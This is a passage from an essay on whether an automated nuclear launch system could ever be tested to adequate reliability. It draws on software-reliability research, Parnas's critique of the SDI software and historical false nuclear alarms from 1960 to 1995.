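An obvious way around this problem is to have several programs vote, much as Lowther and McGiffin propose. Suppose the example had three such programs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an attack, and the machine could launch if two agreed. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same alarm is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. That is nearly low enough, and testing each program 3,000 times would seem sufficient.

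Knight and Leveson tested whether such errors are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a simplified missile-defence program. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar reflections, decided whether they came from a threat and, if so, signalled the launch of an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases and checked their outputs against those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

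Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Some programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers off. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

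Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult and another program may fail on it too. In the example, if one false alarm in 10,000 is strange enough to fool two of the three programs, the chance of a false launch over 50 years is back to 5%. To rule that out, testers would have to show that joint failures are rarer than two in a million, which again takes 1.5 million trials. Butler and Finelli proved that a voting system can be no more reliable than its joint failures allow, so testers must either measure the rate of joint failures directly or assume it is low enough.

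Some supporters of voting criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Their conclusion applied to one small program, and it was that voting might help less than theory predicted, not that it was useless. Judging from later studies, Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, puts the benefit of voting at up to a hundredfold.

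Cost used to be the other drawback. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. The difficult inputs remain, however, and versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by different people.

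The same caution applies to Saltini and Pan's method for checking their ceiling. They would draw a tree of events that starts, for example, with an AI system reporting a threat that doesn't exist, followed by a backup system failing to correct the data and the operators failing to check it. Multiplying the probabilities of these events gives the chance of disaster. The result is only as good as the estimate of how often operators would accept false data that the backup had failed to correct, and there is little evidence on that. Saltini and Pan accept that confident figures may be impossible.

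### How far other evidence can help

Besides test results, an assessor knows who built the machine, how they checked it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods turn this knowledge into a starting estimate, called a prior, and then update it with the test results.

The gain depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose the assessor has no opinion and treats every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely. To be 99.9% sure of no false launch in the next 500 alarms, the assessor needs about half a million failure-free trials. This is fewer than 1.5 million because the assessor averages the chance of a false launch over the possible failure rates, instead of seeking 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit. But any exact prior is hard to defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses the worst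 prior consistent with them.

That caution requires many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared the two approaches for software that needed about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands. The prior that treats all failure rates alike required 4,602 failure-free tests, while one of the conservative priors required 46,861. A similar ratio would raise the half million tests in the example to about five million.

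A strong prior belief that the machine is reliable can reduce the number of tests needed, but that belief needs its own justification. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), imagine an expert who is 99% sure that a program fails on fewer than 5 demands in 10,000. Before any testing, the expert must treat the chance of failure as about 1 in 100, because the remaining 1% of doubt includes the possibility that the program always fails. After 50 failure-free tests, the figure falls to about 6 in 10,000. No amount of testing brings it below 5 in 10,000 unless the expert also accepts that the program might have no faults. For the launch machine, the assessor would therefore need good reason to believe in a failure rate of two in a million before the tests began.

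A manufacturer's record is unlikely to provide that reason. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a company's last ten systems all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. They thought combining a good development record with a long failure-free test would give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

A single failure can do lasting damage to confidence in a machine, depending on how much detail the record gives. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In one of their cases, an assessor who knew which error had occurred permanently lost all confidence in the monitor after one failure, however many successes followed. This happened because the assessor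 had been unable to rule out that a good monitor would never make that error. An assessor who knew only that some error had occurred could regain confidence after a finite number of successes, so the less detailed record made the monitor look better. A launch machine could also look better than it should if its record counted errors without separating false launches from missed attacks.

### Asking less of the software

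British nuclear regulators took a different approach with the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, as Bishop and colleagues recount. The software that would shut the reactor down in an emergency was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down, and a review found that the plant would still be safe enough if the software failed on 1 demand in 1,000. The regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it.

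This is probably the most useful precedent for a launch machine, because it shows how to use software whose reliability testers can only partly demonstrate. If the software wrongly calls for launch in one false alarm out of 1,000, and a separate safeguard stops all but two in 1,000 of those calls, the combination meets the limit of two in a million. The safeguard has to be that reliable on the particular false alarms that the software gets wrong. A machine that decides alone has no separate safeguard unless its designers build one.

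Bishop estimates that testing can typically show software to fail less than once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Extra layers of protection might improve on that, design diversity by a hundredfold and human intervention by tenfold, but the result would still fall short of one failure in a billion hours. Bishop also calculates that if aircraft systems were only as reliable as testing can show, there would be about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year, compared with an actual figure of roughly 40. A machine may therefore be much safer than anyone can prove, but engineers learned this about aircraft from millions of hours of flight, and a launch machine would have no comparable record.

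He proposes to close the rest of the gap by counting the benefit of repairs. Each fault can cause only a limited number of failures before engineers find and fix it, and most failures in an aircraft don't cause a crash. If a fleet has one dangerous fault, and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a fix and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, he expects ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the fleet's life. This works for aircraft because pilots and backup systems can usually cope with a failure. But a false nuclear launch would almost certainly cause disaster, and the first one may leave nobody to fix the fault.

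### What proof can and cannot replace

Formal proof is the only method that could in principle make millions of trials unnecessary, because a proof covers every possible input. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought it might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Progress since then includes a formal verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which Klein and colleagues published in 2009. In a launch machine, a proof could plausibly cover the part that refuses to send an order unless infrared and radar both indicate an attack.

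A proof could not show that the two reports were true, because it compares a program with a mathematical description of what the program should do, and that description may be wrong about the world. There is no complete description of this kind for judging whether a pattern of sensor data is an attack.

Proof can still reduce the number of trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the exact failure probability for the paths through a program that are simple enough to analyse, and runs random tests on the rest. If analysis showed that the launch machine could never fail on 99% of alarms, testers would only need to show a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 on the other 1%, which would take 15,000 trials instead of 1.5 million. They would still have to know that the difficult alarms made up only 1% of the total.

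For programs too opaque to analyse, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) offers a statistical certificate that an AI system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The certificate holds only for inputs within a range specified beforehand, and something else has to detect inputs outside it. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for automated driving, estimates reliability separately for different situations, so that good performance in common, easy situations doesn't mask poor performance in rare, dangerous ones. Both methods help only with the kinds of alarm that someone has anticipated.

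Running more simulated trials cannot remove doubt about whether the simulator is accurate. Suppose the machine passes every simulated alarm, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator misrepresents real alarms so badly that the machine would launch in response to one in 1,000 false alarms in real use. If the simulator is wrong in this way, the machine has a 39% chance of a false launch over 50 years. A 1% chance of a 39% risk is about 0.4%, four times the limit of 1 in 1,000. That figure is the same whether the machine has passed a million simulated alarms or a billion.

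## What can a simulated attack leave out?

Computers can now run millions of simulated alarms in a couple of weeks, so a shortage of trials no longer rules out a statistical case for a launch machine. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their 1993 paper and accepted that faster, cheaper computers had made very long test runs feasible. But they wrote that other doubts had then become more important, such as whether the test harness and the test oracle were completely trustworthy. The harness is the software that feeds simulated signals to the program under test and records its responses, and the oracle checks whether those responses are correct.

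A test harness can easily leave out faults that the launch machine would face in service. For example, it might give the machine a clean list of missile tracks every second. In service, the list would come through radars, relay stations and other programs that might send it late, twice or with errors. Passing a million tests on clean lists would not show how the machine would handle a faulty one.

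### Alarms that the simulator never produces

Let *e* be the share of real false alarms that are of a kind the simulator never produces. Let *s* be the machine's rate of false launches on the kinds it does produce, and *u* the rate on the rest. In service, the overall rate is

(1 − *e*)*s* + *eu*.

Simulated trials measure only *s*, the rate of false launches for the kinds of alarm they include. Even if *s* were zero, the overall rate would be *eu*, where *e* is the share of alarms that are of a kind missing from the simulation and *u* is the rate of false launches for those alarms. Because *u* is unmeasured and could be as high as 1, no number of simulated passes can show that the overall rate is below *e*. If *e* is 1 in 10,000, that limit is fifty times the two in a million that the running example allows, and there is about a 5% chance that at least one of 500 alarms will be of a missing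 kind.

An unfamiliar alarm would not necessarily make the machine launch. The machine would still meet the limit if it launched wrongly in response to no more than one in 50 such alarms. Its designers could program it to do nothing when the data look strange, but it would then miss any real attack that looked strange. To show that it reliably recognises strange data, they would also have to test it on alarms that nobody has thought of.

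### Deciding what the right answer was

Whoever writes a simulated attack scenario knows whether an attack is under way, which makes the oracle seem easy to build, but that knowledge doesn't settle what the machine should have done with the evidence it had. Suppose two trials produce identical sensor readings, one because of an attack and the other because of a fault. A machine that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once, and no human judge could do better. A fairer oracle would be based on whether the evidence was strong enough to justify a launch, so it would also need an estimate of how likely an attack was before the readings came in.

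Some scenarios have no agreed answer. A single missile might be an accident, and a government might not want a nuclear response to it even if it were deliberate. The sensors may also disagree about the size of an attack. The Eastport Study Group, a Pentagon advisory panel, contrasted a report of 600 launches, give or take 400, with one of 600, give or take four, in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The first would cast doubt on the whole assessment, while the second could justify activating a missile defence. Somebody has to decide how precise a report must be to justify activation, and testing can only check whether the machine follows that decision.

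Nobody can mark a million trials by hand, so the oracle that judges the results usually has to be another program, with faults of its own. Knight and Leveson checked 27 programs against a 28th. If the 28th had shared a mistake with one of the others, their experiment would have counted the wrong answer as correct.

### The argument over Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Its planners envisaged using sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit to attack Soviet missiles at every stage of flight. The software might have had to deal with thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys in about 30 minutes, according to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense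 Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990). That would have left people little time to intervene.

David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of programs for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the Pentagon on SDI's computing. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight essays, which appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He had no general objection to defence work. His objection was to the battle-management software, which would track the targets and direct the weapons, and he based it on six characteristics:

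- Nobody would know for certain how the enemy's warheads and decoys behaved until the battle. Programmers would have to make assumptions about them, and a wrong one could be fatal.
- The computers would depend on equipment and links that the enemy would try to destroy. Software had coped with losing parts only where failures were predictable, rare and independent, and where there was spare capacity and no strict deadline.
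- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed.
- The war would be too short for anyone to repair the program. Military software often became reliable only through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.
- The calculations had strict deadlines, but their number depended on the attack. Engineers could not even predict the worst case.
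- The software would have to connect many sensors and weapons, each with large programs of its own that other teams would keep changing.

Parnas wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even aircraft software that had been through ground and flight tests still showed faults in battle.

He also explained why engineers learn less from testing software than from testing most machines. In a system described by continuous mathematics, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, so engineers can infer what happens between two test points. They can't safely do this with software, because a program could handle 599 and 601 missiles correctly and still fail at 600.

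A mathematical proof would cover all three cases. The proved programs that Parnas had seen were well under 500 lines long, but he thought the more serious problem was that nobody knew enough to write a trustworthy specification for SDI. It would have had to describe decoys that the Soviet Union might not yet have designed. Parnas thought that programs which write other programs would not help either, because they too need a specification. Much of the AI of the time copied the rules that human experts used, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy.

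### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were speaking beyond their competence. In *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), a set of drafts, he argued that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex program, or making software reliable without testing it in war. Many existing programs, he said, had parts for emergencies that were too dangerous or expensive to stage. Programmers could test those parts in simulations more demanding than the real environment, and use computers to check proofs about them. He added that the enemy's decoys would need software too, which would also be hard to debug.

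McCarthy's main example was the program that ran AT&T's telephone exchanges. In a draft letter, McCarthy (1985) put it at 50 million lines, compared with an official estimate of 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI. In a draft from three days earlier, he had put the two programs at about the same length. He wrote that the telephone program had worked from the moment AT&T put it into operation, although nobody had tested it "in battle".

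Bell Labs engineers who designed and maintained AT&T's telephone network told Congress, in a letter Adams quotes, that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. The network also has fairly predictable traffic, and a caller who loses a connection can dial again. It is therefore better evidence that people can build a huge program than that they can trust one when it is first used.

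McCarthy was right that there is no such law. But Parnas's main conclusion was that even if the software worked, nobody would have good reason to believe it beforehand. McCarthy came close to agreeing in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (McCarthy, 1985). While arguing that the Soviet Union would not attack to stop SDI's deployment, he noted that even if the system worked very well, perhaps nobody could be sure of it.

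### Building a defence that is easier to test

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, conceded that nobody could hold a full-scale test of a missile defence short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of nuclear offence. Planners trust nuclear missiles because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's. If a missile is on target in 16 of 20 tests, they can expect a similar success rate in a real attack. The panel therefore proposed a defence made up of small battle groups that could act independently, so that testers could try out one group and infer how the whole would perform. According to the panel's preliminary analysis, letting weapon platforms choose targets independently would take only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination.

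Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, and Charles Seitz, another member, defended this view against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in a debate at MIT in 1985. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) summarizes the exchange, in what it admits is a simplification, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." This summary is a little unfair to Seitz and Cohen, since the panel had recommended independent groups largely because they would be easier to test. Cohen also cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked. Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, but a president could not call Moscow to postpone a nuclear war.

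According to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a press report on a Senate hearing, Parnas said that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs. In such designs, a decoy that fools one battle group will fool every other group with the same software, so their failures are not independent. Tests with other decoys would not reveal this problem, however often each group passed. The panel wanted different companies to build different groups. This would help, though Knight and Leveson found that programmers working separately often make the same mistakes.

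The panel's proposal suits missile defence much better than retaliation. Missile defence can be divided into many small decisions, and a mistake in one need not ruin the rest. Retaliation depends on a single judgement that the country is under attack, and testers cannot establish how reliable that judgement is by testing a small part of it.

### What the simulators assumed

The panel still expected to rely heavily on simulation, which it thought could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing if done with unprecedented care. It wanted several simulators checked against one another, "red teams" to devise attacks, and simulated data fed into equipment already in service so that the tests included real hardware. It also warned that people often overlook validation, which means making sure that a simulation is realistic, and that new sensors do not always behave as expected at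 first.

Yet the panel also wanted the simulators to share models, so that they would give similar results for similar inputs. Comparing their results could then expose a programming mistake in one simulator, but not a wrong assumption in the shared models. If those models were built on the assumption that decoys cool faster than warheads, every simulator would give wrong results for a decoy with a heater in it.

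The Pentagon later planned a National Test Bed, a network of simulators centred in Colorado. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, put the network's estimated cost at more than $900 million through 1993. GAO's *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing* (1990) noted that only an actual missile attack could demonstrate the first phase of the defence, so simulation would have to provide much of the evidence that it was feasible.

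GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) examined simulations of Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed fleet of interceptors in orbit. The SDI office had used them to assess whether the interceptors would provide the desired protection if they worked as planned, and believed they would. GAO found that the effectiveness estimates rested on many unproven assumptions. Simulations that assume the interceptors will work can help engineers decide early in design whether a plan is worth pursuing, but they cannot be evidence that the assumption is true.

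### No nuclear system has had a real test

Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto made a broader objection to Parnas's standard in *Re: Predicting system reliability* (Spencer, 1991), a message to an online forum on computer risks. He wrote that none of the complex systems for fighting a nuclear war had ever been evaluated under nuclear attack, including the ones that had supposedly kept the peace for 40 years. No aircraft manufacturer tests its planes in the worst conceivable turbulence, and one of the space shuttle's emergency landing procedures had never been tried. Engineers routinely infer worst-case behaviour from milder tests. Spencer thought that a demand to test the worst case was often a disguised call to cancel the project.

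This is a good objection, and it applies to the people in nuclear command as much as to machines. But inferring from milder tests works best where the physics is continuous, as it is for a wing that bends further in a stronger wind. Software can behave differently, as an example in Spencer's own message shows. When a chip manufacturer started its nightly batch of simulations, the sudden load exposed a fault in code that was already widely used. The fault caused a failure only if an interruption arrived within about a hundred nanoseconds.

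The objection is also stronger for deterrence than for safety. McCarthy was right that a deterrent does not have to be perfect, because an enemy who cannot be sure that a defence will fail has some reason not to attack. Deterrence can tolerate some doubt about whether a machine would retaliate, but doubt about whether it might launch by mistake has no such benefit.

### How much of Parnas's case still stands

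Some of what Parnas wrote is out of date. He did not expect another 20 years of research to make the SDI software possible, and he thought claims for automatic programming were greatly exaggerated. AI now writes large programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Proofs now cover much longer programs than those he had seen, such as the operating-system core seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C, and AI has made proofs much easier to produce. The difficulty of connecting many large programs, Parnas's sixth, is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 1985.

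AI may also weaken his point about repairs, since it might find and fix a fault within minutes. But the corrected program would go into the battle untested. If a machine controls launches, the first sign of a fault might be a false launch, and a repair would then come too late.

His points about unknown targets, unrealistic tests and untrustworthy specifications still hold, because they concern what people know about a future attack. Writing code faster does not reveal what an enemy's decoys will look like. In a later missile-defence dispute, for example, an employee of the contractor TRW alleged that the company's software for telling warheads from decoys performed far worse than TRW had reported. As Bowyer recounts, a review team judged the programs well designed and said they worked properly, provided that the Pentagon's information about the enemy's warheads and decoys was not wrong.

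A program that learns from examples doesn't need a complete written specification. But there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack, so its examples would have to come from a simulator built on someone's assumptions about what an attack looks like.

AI could probably help more by inventing thousands of strange test alarms that human testers would not have thought of. This should reduce *e*, the share of real alarms missing from the simulator. But AI could not show how small *e* had become, because *e* also depends on what happens outside the simulator.

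Parnas's argument applies less strongly to a defence against a few missiles. Bowyer suggests that such a system seems more feasible because designers could give it far more capacity than it needs, so some failures would not matter. If half the interceptors miss, a country can fire more. Spare interceptors do not prevent a false launch, however, and the only comparable margin of safety against one is to require stronger evidence before launching.

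### An enemy who chooses the test

A failure rate is an average over some mix of situations. For natural false alarms, the mix may be fairly stable, because sunlight glints off clouds about as often whether or not a launch machine exists. But an attacker can choose the situation. Suppose testers simulate 1,000 kinds of attack equally often, and the machine misses every attack of one kind and no others. Its measured miss rate is 0.1%, which is accurate for that mix. If an enemy finds out which kind it misses and uses only that kind, the miss rate in the war is 100%.

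To rule out defeat by an attack the simulation left out, testers would have to show that no attack within the enemy's means can defeat the machine. Random trials cannot show that, however many are run. Red teams can look for weaknesses, but even if they find none, the enemy may think of an attack they did not.

Bowyer noted that telephone exchanges, space shuttles and nuclear power plants, unlike SDI, do not face an intelligent opponent trying to fool them. A chess program does face one, but its opponent cannot change the starting position. In a missile attack, the enemy would decide when to begin, from where, and with what mix of warheads and decoys.

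An enemy could learn about the machine from spies as well as from published tests and military exercises. At the MIT debate, Parnas alluded to a man named Walker, who spied for years while holding a US security clearance. With a stolen copy of the program, an enemy could run millions of simulated attacks against it as easily as its owners could, and would need only one that worked. The owners could keep changing the program, but every change would make the existing test record less relevant.

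The enemy would face some of the same uncertainty. It could not rehearse its attack against the real system, and it might not know whether its copy of that system was current. If the attack failed, it could expect retaliation. The machine might therefore deter a cautious government that had beaten it many times in simulation.

A country has no reason to provoke a false launch against itself, but a third party might provoke one if it wanted two nuclear powers to destroy each other. An enemy might also stage harmless feints, hoping the machine's owners would switch it off or make it harder to trigger. Suppose feints raised the number of alarms from ten a year to 1,000. Even if the machine mistook only two in a million alarms for an attack, the yearly chance of a false launch would rise from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500.

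### What self-driving cars suggest

Developers of self-driving cars use simulation heavily, but they can also test on roads. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, concludes that such real-world testing is essential for finding latent failures, which stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger them. She warns that relying only on simulation for AI in weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She recommends physical test ranges and standard methods of evaluation rather than a general ban.

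Road tests expose a car to situations that nobody thought to put into the simulator. They also let engineers check the simulator by comparing its predictions with what happened on a drive. A test car can have a safety driver ready to take over, and most mistakes do not kill anyone. Other road users are unpredictable, but few try to make the car fail.

Test ranges provide some real data for missile defence. Nuclear warning also gets real data from ordinary rocket launches, which its satellites detect on almost every shift. Engineers can therefore check how well a simulator reproduces events that are not attacks, but not how well it reproduces an attack.

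The closest equivalent to a road test would be to run the launch machine, disconnected from any weapon, alongside the existing crews and record what it would have done. This check would be valuable but slow. At ten alarms a year, it would take 30 years to collect 300 real alarms. If the simulator could have produced every one of them, testers could be 95% confident that *e* was below about 1%. That is still 5,000 times the false-launch rate that the example allows, so they would also need evidence about how the machine handles unfamiliar alarms. If an unfamiliar alarm occurred, engineers could add it to the simulator, and they would know that their earlier tests had left it out.

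## What happened when warning systems met events nobody had planned for?

On 5 October 1960, the American warning system reported with 99.9% certainty that the United States was under massive Soviet missile attack. A radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon. As Borning explains in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), such radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a real attack, and people quickly realised that this report was false.

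A simulation designed beforehand would probably have left out the moon, because anyone who thought to simulate it would also have put it in the specification. Borning notes that, for the same reason, a proof that the program met its specification would not have helped. But he accepts that routine operation exposes this kind of fault quickly. The moon rises every day, so a launch machine running alongside the crews, with no weapons attached, would soon have encountered a moonrise.

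### A simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Declassified documents suggest that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulated data somehow passed into the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual account, that a technician had put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. His command had asked for a separate test computer but had been refused the money.

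Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had evidence that ruled out a real mass attack. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars, also working, detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Senior officers conferred and dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

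Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for the nuclear forces. Brown had some reason to play the episode down, but his account is probably right because it was top secret and Carter could check it.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes similar events on the Soviet side. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing the system to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. An alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In March 1979 the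 system was using the path of an American missile for calibration and treated it as real.

Test, training and calibration data caused at least three false alarms in under two years. An engineer listing dangerous events to simulate would probably not include a false alarm caused by the simulator itself.

### A 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages failed and turned some of the zeros into twos.

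The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a false alert on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Such missiles could arrive in about 15 minutes, so the duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

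According to a NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), false numbers kept appearing for roughly 20 minutes on 3 June. A smaller incident had occurred on 28 May. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to try to find it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD's officers could not see the false warnings because they had no display of what their system was transmitting.

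Testers could easily have simulated this failure by deliberately corrupting some messages. An ordinary error-detecting code would have caught most of the errors, and Borning calls the lack of one a grave oversight. But a test of the attack-assessment program alone would have passed, since that program was working correctly.

A phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, and Kimball places it in June 1980. June seems more likely, because the time of night fits and the faulty chip could have produced the figure 2,200, though not 250.

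### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then others, five in all. Real missiles would have needed about 30 minutes to arrive. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. The picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch, however, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. (If Podvig is right that the operators had this picture, the designers can't yet have removed the visual channel that Ryabikhin describes.)

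*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies sunlight as the most likely cause. The satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line, as can happen near the autumn equinox, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. Oko had formally entered service in December 1982, so this was its first autumn on duty. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted glare, but at that angle the clouds reflected far more of it than usual. A simulator built on the designers' assumptions would have shown the plan working.

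Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data. He had no missiles and no authority to launch any, and three higher command centres stood between him and any decision. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically anyway. Podvig argues that it could have led at most to a "preliminary command", which connects the lines that carry a launch order but does not launch anything. The leadership would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov is nevertheless often said to have prevented a nuclear war single-handed, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) even describes the word "LAUNCH" on his screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation.

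Podvig is convincing about Petrov's authority, but it is less certain what the leaders would have done. Korobushin's timetable allowed time to launch before impact. Podvig accepts that this was technically possible, though he thinks Soviet planners had rejected it as too risky. Petrov's judgement was still correct and took courage, and he could not have known how his superiors would react.

### A research rocket from Norway

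On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected a large rocket rising from northern Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, carrying instruments to study the upper atmosphere. A missile fired from a submarine in nearby waters could have reached Moscow in 15 minutes or less. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much bigger than any previously fired from that site.

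The rocket flew towards the North Pole. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a nuclear strike, to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source has confirmed Yeltsin's account, and there is some evidence that officials showed him how the terminal worked a day after the launch. Even if he did use it, no account suggests that anyone issued the preliminary command.

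Testers could certainly have simulated a large research rocket, but would have been less likely to simulate a government office failing to pass on a letter.

### Would a machine have fired?

A machine set to fire on a single report of an attack would have fired in 1960, November 1979 and 1983. It would also have fired in June 1980 if it had taken its data from the faulty line, and in 1995 if a single missile was enough to trigger it.

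A machine that read the satellites and radars directly, and launched only when both indicated an attack, would not have launched in any of the first four cases. The Norwegian rocket might have triggered a launch, because it was a real rocket that both kinds of sensor could have detected correctly. A machine that also waited for nuclear explosions would not have launched in any of the five cases.

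So technical checks could have done much of what is usually credited to human judgement. In 1979 and 1980, the officers' best evidence that the warnings were false was that the sensors had detected nothing, and a program can also compare warnings with sensor reports. But it would have to receive those reports independently of the system that produced the warning. If it had taken both its satellite and its radar reports from NORAD's computer in November 1979, both could have come from the simulated attack.

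Petrov's reasoning is harder to turn into a rule. He thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. A rule that ignored any attack of fewer than, say, 50 missiles would have stopped the 1983 alarm, but not the 1979 one, when screens showed 1,400. It would also miss a small real attack.

People also ignored instructions, which a machine programmed to follow them would not have done. On 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. Odom (1979) writes in the White House memorandum *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have started a higher-level call that included the defence secretary. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact kept slipping. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling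 out of orbit. In the mid-1970s, Podvig writes, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on alert, and only one obeyed.

In both cases people were right to hesitate, but the same hesitation would have been dangerous if the missile or the order had been real. Odom wrote that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

### How often the alarms came

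Hart and Goldwater give the best public figures on ambiguous warnings. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, or about changes to the sensors. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about 98 a year. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level, a threat assessment conference: the falling rocket body, the simulated attack, a Soviet training launch in March 1980 and the faulty chip. Nobody had ever convened the top-level conference, which brings in the president.

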